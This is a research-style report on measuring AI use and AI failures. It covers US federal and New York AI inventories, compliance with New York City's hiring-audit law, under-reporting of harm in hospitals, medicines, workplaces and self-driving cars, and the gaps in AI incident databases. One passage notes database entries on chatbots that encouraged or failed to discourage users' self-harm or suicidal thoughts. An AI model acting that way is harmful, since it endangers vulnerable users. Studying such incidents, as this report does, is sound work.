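OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026. Its 3,611 uses were 69% more than in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105% because it starts from an early 2024 total of 1,757. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* gave the same total when the departments of Justice, Education and Transportation had not yet published their inventories. Brookings' percentages imply a final 2024 total of about 2,130, so the early total left out some 370 uses.

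Much of the later growth also came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that it had started to include research and development in its list. If so, the 2024 list had only about 4% of the uses NASA reported a year later. Part of that gap exists because the rules exempt some research. But NASA also cited feedback on its 2024 submission, which suggests that some of the 407 extra uses should have been on the 2024 list.

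The new inventory still has at least one known gap. Brookings notes that it does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, although such uses are not among OMB's stated exclusions. The inventory also includes some overcounting, because a few agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, sometimes more than once.

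Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, found that most entries had only a one-sentence description and few had more than a paragraph. Some agencies also published less than they had the year before. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had explained in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but gave much less detail in 2025.

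### Safeguards for high-impact uses

Agencies rated 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact, a label for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. For each of these uses, the form has questions about eight safeguards, including testing before deployment, an independent review, staff training and a way to appeal. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tabulation of OMB's data, counts 317 or 318 blanks for each safeguard, or about 71% of the high-impact uses. The number hardly varies, so agencies seem to have answered either all eight questions or none. They reported an established appeal process for 16 uses and one in progress for 78, and said appeals did not apply to 34.

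OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed uses, and the 445 include others, so the 71% does not measure how often agencies broke the rules. Brookings counted only the deployed uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required information. But a use failed if even one safeguard was missing or still "in process", and agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, more than two months after their public inventories were due. A use therefore counts as incomplete even if its agency truthfully reported in January that the work was unfinished. A blank is less useful to readers than an "in process" answer, because it doesn't show whether the safeguard exists.

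Agencies can also avoid the safeguard questions altogether by rating a use as something other than high-impact. The share of uses with this label varies enormously:

| Agency | Uses listed | Rated high-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
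| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this reflects what the agencies do. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research and that it had assessed the impact of every use. It is harder to see why a health department with 447 uses would have only two that seriously affect people.

The signs of inconsistency are clearer within departments. Brookings found that one office of the Justice Department rated PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another office listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. PATTERN has played a part in decisions about early release. At Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency removed the high-impact label from uses whose output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, but the border agency kept it on uses it described in similar terms.

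The definition had become narrower. In 2024, the stricter rules applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas the new rule requires the AI to be the principal basis for it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the 207 that agencies had put in the riskier group in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be a correct reading of the new rule, but agencies no longer have to disclose the same information about these systems.

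### New York State's 19 programs

New York State published its first inventory on 30 December 2025. Thirteen of roughly 100 state agencies listed a total of 19 programs, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*. The programs ranged from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people.

The state's scope is narrower than the federal one. The law, published in the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*, covers AI that may "directly impact the public" by controlling or meaningfully influencing matters such as policing, hiring, benefits and child welfare. It leaves out basic automation that follows fixed rules. The state's technology office can also withhold information that would endanger computer security or that is exempt under the state's freedom-of-information law. A list could therefore be short partly because the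 law permits these omissions.

Dru Rai, the director of the technology office, nevertheless told a budget hearing in February 2026 that the list was probably "smaller than it should be". He was not sure whether agencies had withheld entries for safety or privacy reasons, and the office has not published how many it left out. The office had not independently validated the disclosures, according to a disclaimer that came with the inventory.

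Reporters at New York Focus compared the list with contract records and agencies' public statements. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed a document checker and a translation tool, but not the face recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. State contract records showed that both the State Police and the state's homeland security division used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, but only the homeland security division had listed it. The list also omitted a contractor's AI for monitoring and training caseworkers, which the children's services office had publicised, and the chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments.

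Counting one chatbot per county, the inventory appears to have omitted ten systems. If all ten belonged on it, it covered at most 66% of what it should have (19 of 29). Without the county chatbots, the maximum is 86% (19 of 22). Coverage could be lower, since the reporters may have missed other systems. But some of the ten may have been left out for legitimate reasons. The State Police said they used Dataminr only for notifications and not for criminal investigations, and the state may have withheld their entry. Onondaga County said it had not taken part in the first round but would join the next.

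Some agencies may not have known what to report. State auditors found in April 2025 that agencies had a brief policy but no clear guidance, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The auditors described staff training as "non-existent" and predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses of AI. The technology office says it has since given agencies more documentation and training. The second inventory is due on 30 December 2026.

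The city's government also relies on self-reporting. A state audit in September 2026 raised this reliance as a recurring concern, along with the fact that some of the city's AI risk assessments are voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies mainly to private employers. It prohibits them from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people in New York City unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

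The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may point to discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the result, but not to reach 0.8.

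Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether employers were posting audits and notices for applicants in *Null Compliance*. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both.

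The share of employers that broke the law may be lower than 95%. Some may use no automated tools, or use them in ways that fall outside the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Some employers could also have emailed their notices or posted an audit where the students did not find it. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, two supplied audits that the search had missed and 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

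Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The rate of compliance with this part of the law could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 14 did. The website search cannot narrow this range because it does not show how many employers used a covered tool.

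There is some evidence that employers hold back unfavourable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors in a companion study told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test. Both findings can be true, because an audit contains many ratios and a tool fails if any one of them is below 0.8. Stronger evidence comes from several audit firms, which said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to post it. One employer had posted an audit with low ratios for two groups and taken it down before the study began. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

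The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on so few people would be unreliable. These exclusions removed 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

### A second look at 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the law's enforcement in December 2025. DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, DCWP had caught about 6% of them. But the problems were only potential, and one company could account for several, so the figures do not show how many of the 32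 broke the law.

Both reviews looked at the same companies, so the difference must come from how they checked them. The Comptroller's staff found that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and they presumed that the same failings had affected its work beyond the 32 companies.

The 32 companies had all posted something, so neither review could show how many employers should have posted an audit but had not. The city mostly relied on complaints to find those employers, which is a weak method because applicants often cannot tell that software has ranked them. Complaints may also fail to get through. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024.

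### When nobody checks who is in scope

The federal inventory and the city's hiring law both define their scope in a way that is hard to check. An agency has to judge whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and an employer has to judge whether a tool's score counts for more than any other factor. Both judgements depend on how much weight a person gives to a computer's output, which nobody outside the organisation can see and the organisation itself may not know. Friedler suggested to FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Wright and colleagues similarly recommend covering any tool that turns data on applicants into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. An inspector could then check whether a tool is covered by looking at the software.

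The federal rules make at least some decisions about scope visible. Agencies marked 110 uses as "presumed high-impact" but not actually high-impact, and *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts another 24 entries that agencies declined to detail. Researchers can look up the 110 uses and question the agencies' reasoning. But a New York City employer that decides its tool is out of scope does not have to tell anyone. If employers had to file a short statement that they used no covered tool, inspectors could test that claim, and the website search could have separated employers that claimed an exemption from those that had ignored the law.

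Someone would still have to test the claims. New York State's technology office can legally demand any information it needs from any agency, yet it published the state's inventory without validating it. Reporters found the State Police's use of Dataminr in state contract records, and the technology office could search the same records for every company that sells AI to the state. In New York City, DCWP has agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their hiring tools where appropriate. That could show how employers use a tool's scores, if DCWP also visits companies that have posted nothing.

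## How much do incident reports miss in fields where someone has counted?

Nobody has measured what share of all AI incidents companies and agencies report. Researchers have measured reporting rates in medicine and workplace safety, where they can look for harm in records that exist whether or not anyone files a report. Those rates run from about 1% to a little over half. Self-driving cars are the closest case to AI, and their makers must legally report crashes. In the most revealing example, a company reported a crash but left out the worst part.

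### Hospitals

American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, must track the harm their care causes. They rely heavily on incident reports from staff. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) tested how much of this harm the reports captured.

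The study randomly sampled 780 of the roughly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then examined 420 cases in detail. They found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital and asked whether its reporting systems had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

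The true reporting rate may be somewhat higher, because hospitals were asked about the events two years later and some may have lost the reports or withheld them for fear of liability. Some events also didn't involve a mistake, so the missing 86% are not all hidden errors.

Staff were no more likely to report events that caused serious harm. They had reported two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. The type of event mattered much more. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Hospital administrators said that staff would not have considered 62% of the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but had not reported this time. Reporting those too would have raised the reporting rate to only 38%, so if the administrators were right, most of the unreported events were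 missed because staff did not consider them reportable.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, found a far lower reporting rate at three hospitals with strong safety programmes. Their reviewers searched 795 patient records for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or an antidote, investigated each one, and found 354 harmful events. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reports contained four. According to a breakdown in American Medical News (2011), the record review found four deaths and the voluntary reports included none.

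The study's total of 393 events is the sum of the three counts, so either no two methods found the same event or the total includes duplicates. Either way, voluntary reports covered about 1% of the harm. The record review seems to have missed little. At one hospital, a check of everything known about each patient showed that the review had identified 95% of the harmed patients, while voluntary reporting had identified none.

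Part of the difference between 1% and 14% probably comes from what counted as a report. HHS OIG also counted entries in specialised records, such as infection logs, which a hospital may keep whether or not anyone reports an event.

The same problem affects a more recent figure. HHS OIG repeated its study for patients who left hospital in October 2018, and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals missed about half of the events. For another 16% it was unclear whether the hospital had captured them, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%. This time, an event counted as captured if it was in any surveillance system. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) notes that a review of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring 40%. The large apparent improvement since the first study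 may therefore have come from hospitals getting better at searching for harm, without their staff reporting much more of it.

### From the hospital to the regulator

A hospital may record an event without reporting it to an outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) followed the 94 events that hospitals captured in the 2018 sample. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them externally, and they reported five. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm.

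Some hospitals had wrongly concluded that an infection did not meet the reporting criteria. Others could not say whether they had reported an event, and HHS OIG counted these events as unreported. With a sample of only 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. Reporting was even worse in the 2008 sample, where state rules covered 35 of the 293 events and hospitals had reported three events to the states.

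The losses at each stage compound. If hospitals capture between 35% and 51% of the events they must report, and pass on a third of those, regulators hear about 12% to 17%. This estimate is rough because hospitals may be better at capturing the kinds of harm that the rules cover.

Even injuries that are hard to overlook are not always reported to regulators. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and sent a Medicare resident to hospital, according to a September 2025 report included in a list of HHS OIG's work on *Adverse Events*.

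### Medicines

Doctors, pharmacists and others can report suspected side effects of medicines to a local or national body. These reports are called spontaneous because someone has to decide to send them. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results were between 82% and 98%.

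If a regulator has received 100 reports of a reaction, the true number of cases is about 560 if 82% are missing, about 1,700 if 94% are missing, and 5,000 if 98% are missing. Anyone who uses these studies to scale up a count of reports could therefore be wrong by a factor of nine, even using only rates from the middle half of the results.

The results varied so much partly because the studies used very different methods and looked for different reactions. A search that includes every mild rash will find more unreported reactions than a search for liver failure alone. The setting seems to matter less, since the review found no significant difference between general practice and hospitals.

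Serious drug reactions were reported more often than others in some studies but not in all. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, so doctors were about four times as likely to report a serious reaction as a reaction of any kind. In five hospital studies, the under-reporting rate for serious reactions was 95%. The median was 85% in nineteen studies that each looked at one serious reaction to one drug.

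Spontaneous reports are not a representative sample. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compared a year of spontaneous reports in Germany with cases that researchers had recorded systematically in hospital emergency departments. Patients in the spontaneous reports were a median of 12 years younger and took two drugs instead of seven. The spontaneous reports often concerned new drugs and drugs in the news. Multiplying the number of reports by 17 might give roughly the right total, but it would still misrepresent who is harmed and by what.

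### Workplace accidents

Dutch employers must immediately tell the labour inspectorate about any accident at work that leads to death, permanent injury or a hospital admission. In 2021 the inspectorate compared employers' reports with hospital data. Employers were reporting about 1,750 accidents a year, while hospitals were admitting about 3,600 people a year after accidents at work. The inspectorate concluded that employers did not report about 52% of the accidents they were required to.

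The Netherlands Court of Audit examined this estimate in *Focus op onveilige arbeidsomstandigheden* (2023) and judged it to be more of a minimum. Another 9,500 people a year go to hospital with a serious work injury but are not admitted. Some of them have permanent injuries, which employers must also report, but nobody knows how many, so the inspectorate left out the whole group. If one in ten had a permanent injury, employers would be failing to report about 62% of reportable accidents.

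The inspectorate made a second estimate, in an unpublished appendix, that put under-reporting at 66%, with a 95% range of 58% to 71%. It told the auditors that it had left the appendix out because the result was not reliable enough. A letter to parliament from the social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2024) links the higher figure to a national survey of working conditions. The minister accepted that under-reporting was very high, whichever figure was right.

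A 2005 study for the ministry also found that employers failed to report about half of these accidents. Reporting was legally required throughout, and the maximum fine for breaking this rule rose from €4,500 to €50,000 in 2013. But between 2016 and 2022 the inspectorate imposed only about 1,600 fines for late or missing reports, averaging €1,500. Spread over roughly 13,000 unreported accidents, the fines come to less than €200 per accident.

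In November 2025 the inspectorate began a pilot with the emergency call centre to identify accidents that employers had not reported, according to the ministry's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). The inspectorate still does not know how many employers deliberately fail to report accidents.

### Crashes involving automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

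The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car is hit. Companies have extra reporting duties for less serious crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Those that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

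NHTSA publishes most of the information, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still sees all three. Outsiders may learn the date, place and severity of a crash but not what the software did.

The 2025 amendment reduced what companies have to report:

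| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Minor crashes of self-driving vehicles | Any property damage | Damage above $1,000, or the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
| Level 2 car towed away, with no other trigger | Report | No report |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |
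| Month without a crash | Company reports that it had none | No report |

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA explains that minor bumps, many of which involved another driver hitting a stationary self-driving car, rarely gave it anything to act on. Narrowing the scope does not create an undercount, but it means that a fall in reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer cars. The last two changes in the table do more to make completeness harder to check. When two companies had to report the same crash, a missing report from one of them stood out. Someone could also test a company's monthly statement that it had no crashes.

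The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but said the amendment did not meaningfully address under-reporting. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged while planning to make it a permanent regulation.

The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. An operator that monitors its own driverless taxis will learn of nearly every crash, but a carmaker may never hear that a customer who hit a tree was using driver assistance. Carmakers whose vehicles send back more data will probably report more crashes and therefore look less safe.

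Matching company reports with police, insurance or court records would give a reporting rate like those for hospitals and workplaces. Matching would work better for driverless taxis than for driver assistance, because police at the scene often cannot tell whether the software was on.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

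Cruise discussed the crash with state and federal regulators the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, but its representatives did not point it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise showed its officials ended when the taxi first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, and that internet problems had probably kept regulators from seeing it clearly. That account cannot explain why Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

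The California department learned from another government agency that the taxi had moved again. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's public utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

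A study that only matched crashes with reports would have counted this one as a success because Cruise reported it within a day, even though the report was seriously misleading. An omission like this is also hard for the public to find, because the missing detail would normally appear in the written account, which companies can ask NHTSA to withhold.

### Legal duties, visibility and cost

The rates from medicine and workplaces are higher where the law requires a report, but not reliably so:

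| Events | Legal duty to report them individually? | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at three US hospitals, 2004 | No | 1% |
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies | Usually not | 6% |
| Harm to US Medicare patients, internal reports, 2008 | No | 14% |
| Harm that US hospitals had to report to states, 2008 | Yes | 9% at most |
| Captured harm that US hospitals had to report outside, 2018 | Yes | 33% |
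| Serious accidents at Dutch workplaces | Yes | 48% at most |
| Serious falls in US nursing homes | Yes | 57% |

Some of the advantage exists because laws tend to cover narrow categories of events that are fairly easy to recognise, such as a fall or a hospital admission. The 33% is also a share of the events that hospitals had already noticed, so it leaves out the hardest part, which is noticing them.

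The visibility of a harm predicts whether it will be reported better than its severity does. The hospital studies offer little evidence that people reliably report the worst cases, and the drug studies are mixed. A fall happens at a particular moment and is easy to recognize, while an infection or a blood clot develops over days and can look like part of the illness. Some harm appears only after the patient has gone home.

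Reporting an incident usually burdens the person who files the report, while the benefit goes mostly to future patients and workers. A nurse gives up time during a shift, and nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2008 hospital sample. A Dutch employer who reports an accident may face an inspection, and the inspectorate lists fear of lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and bad publicity among the reasons employers don't report. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes are one attempt to reduce this burden. Many Dutch employers also did not know that they had to report, or which accidents counted.

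### Why these rates do not transfer directly to AI

The 14% reporting rate in hospitals is not a reliable estimate of the rate at AI companies. It is an average across 189 hospitals, so no single hospital could change it much. Only a few companies make frontier AI, so the overall rate could change greatly if one of them decided to report everything or nothing.

Harm in hospitals is also common enough to find by random sampling. About a quarter of the Medicare patients in the 2008 study were harmed, so a sample of 780 was enough to find 302 events. A random sample of that size would probably miss a rare AI failure.

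Finally, the people who calculated these rates used records kept for another purpose, such as patients' charts and hospital admissions. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the log of its conversations, which the company itself holds. Even a complete log may not show what a user did after the conversation.

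## How many AI failures never reach an incident database?

Nobody knows, because the three main AI incident databases all take most of their cases from the news. A failure that no journalist hears about is likely to be missing from all three, and the company responsible rarely reports it either. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with securities filings and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%) there.

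### How the databases find incidents

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, modeling it on aviation's records of past accidents. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, most contributors send in articles about failures they happen to read about, rather than searching systematically.

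The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A small model discards events that look irrelevant and a larger one checks the rest, so an incident that the small model wrongly discards is not checked again. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the number of entries as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Either way, the software rejects at least 97% of the events it examines, though most of those rejected are probably ordinary AI news.

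The third database is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. It also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication.

| Database | What counts | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Harm or near harm involving AI, including allegations | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| OECD monitor | Incidents (harm occurred) and hazards (harm was plausible) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |
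| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | 905 (May 2024) |

The AIAAIC figure, from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), is out of date. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases in September 2026, AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 incidents. AIID had about half that number, so AIAAIC must have added roughly 1,400. The OECD monitor added 6,129 that were in neither.

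### How definitions change the count

For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched two of the databases in August 2024 for incidents affecting workers. The OECD monitor had 600 from the United States alone over the previous 19 months, while AIID had 57 from all countries and years. But software had automatically labelled the monitor's 600 as affecting workers, and 35% of them were threats of future harm, leaving about 390 others. Ledford chose the 57 by hand from 126 keyword search results, keeping only those in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk at work. A hand check of the monitor's 390 would probably have removed many of them too, so the comparison does not show how many real cases AIID had missed.

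The gap is also large for children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 was harmed or plausibly could have been. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. These counts exclude duplicates, so an incident in two databases counts under only one of them, and AIID may have listed more than 47.

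Even databases that define an incident the same way can have different counts, because their editors may disagree about where one incident ends and the next begins. AIID has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that an editor could instead treat the harm to each family as its own incident. AIID has separate entries for some Tesla crashes, but also one entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Similarly, if a chatbot gives the same bad advice to thousands of people, editors could count one incident or thousands.

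*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched AIID for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. Twelve entries matched, but they represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Six entries were about individual people, so nearly all of the estimate came from the other six. These were three safety tests and three broader accounts, one of which relied on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

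### From a New Jersey school to a database entry

The same framework describes six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI played a part. A record has to survive and reach a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a case that shows how easily an incident can be lost before it reaches a database.

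In the summer of 2023, AI-generated nude images of female students allegedly circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Some students and staff said they had seen the images in private group chats. If they had all kept quiet, nobody else would have known. If they had mistaken the images for real photographs, the school might have treated the matter as harassment unrelated to AI.

The school learned of the images in October. The case nearly went no further, because the police could not recover any of the images and had little to investigate. It became public largely because one parent wrote to the others urging them to demand a better response, and a group of parents wrote up their dealings with the school. The local council then acknowledged the incident, and newspapers as far away as Britain covered it.

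Press coverage still did not guarantee an entry. Richards and colleagues say that contributors submit to AIID only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the media. Someone submitted this one, and AIID could include it despite the missing images because it accepts allegations. A database that required proof of harm might have rejected it.

Losses compound across the steps. If 80% of incidents passed each of the six steps, only 26% would end up in the database. At 60% per step, the share would be under 5%. These pass rates are invented, and the real ones vary with the kind of harm. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will pass nearly every step, since police and regulators investigate it and reporters cover the investigations.

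### Which failures drop out

Some failures have no visible victim. One example in the framework is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Such a model could harm far more people than a chatbot that shocks one user, but the chatbot is much more likely to be recorded in an incident database.

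Near misses can also easily go unrecorded. AIID accepts them and has an entry on Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which people on the street could see. But when a safeguard stops a failure just in time, usually only the operator knows. Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, therefore proposes a confidential system for reporting near misses, modelled on aviation's, in which companies would not be punished for what they report.

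Language and geography also affect which failures are recorded. Richards and colleagues found that almost all of AIID's reports were in English. The OECD monitor should have less of this bias because it draws on news from around the world, but it uses only outlets judged reputable and international, so it may miss failures covered only by small local papers.

AIID also depends on a small group of people. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its submissions. Seven of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. The researchers suggest this may reflect the interests of a few editors who submitted many of the reports. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, but *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the drop to a data collection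 problem rather than fewer incidents.

Press attention also shifts. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of accidents with robots fell after 2018 while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some grew as a share of coverage, some shrank, and others came and went. A theme's share can fall even as its incidents increase, because another theme grows faster.

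Two of these effects push the totals in opposite directions. Journalists report more AI failures as AI attracts more attention, but a single failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure against AI failures, suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger in AIID. If so, the database is missing a growing share of incidents even as its total rises. However, nobody has measured either effect.

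### What the overlap could show

Researchers could estimate the total number of incidents by capture–recapture if they knew how many two databases share, but no published study appears to give that number. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* says only that AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same sources. Allmendinger and colleagues must have found shared incidents when they merged the databases, and the data they released may show how many.

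The total estimated from the merged figures depends heavily on how much the databases overlap. If the OECD monitor also lists a quarter of the 2,872 incidents in the other two databases, or 718, then it lists 6,847 in all, including the 6,129 that only it has. The two-list formula then estimates the total at 2,872 × 6,847 / 718, or about 27,400.

| Share of the 2,872 that the OECD monitor also lists | Estimated total |
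|---|---|
| 50% | 15,100 |
| 25% | 27,400 |
| 10% | 64,200 |

These totals would probably be too low, because the databases are not independent. *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* lists AIAAIC among the main contributors to AIID, with 25 entries.

A more serious limitation is that the method can only estimate incidents that had some chance of being on each list. The estimate would include a failure that one newspaper covered and every database missed, but not failures that happened inside a company and never became public, however many there were. Even a perfect overlap count would therefore only give the number of AI failures that could have made the news.

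### Do the databases also count too much?

Lists based on press reports include some trivial events and some that AI did not cause. The *Kaleidoscope* proceedings note that one AIAAIC entry, about the ethics of some academic authors and the way journals had screened their work, does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. The OECD monitor sometimes records articles about general trends or possible weaknesses as single events. In 8% of the child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied, the reports did not support any category of harm to an individual child.

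It can also be impossible to establish that AI caused the harm. Paeth and colleagues explain that this requires knowing what would have happened without the system. There may be no way to work that out, especially if the operator did not keep adequate logs. Editors working from a news story usually have even less information.

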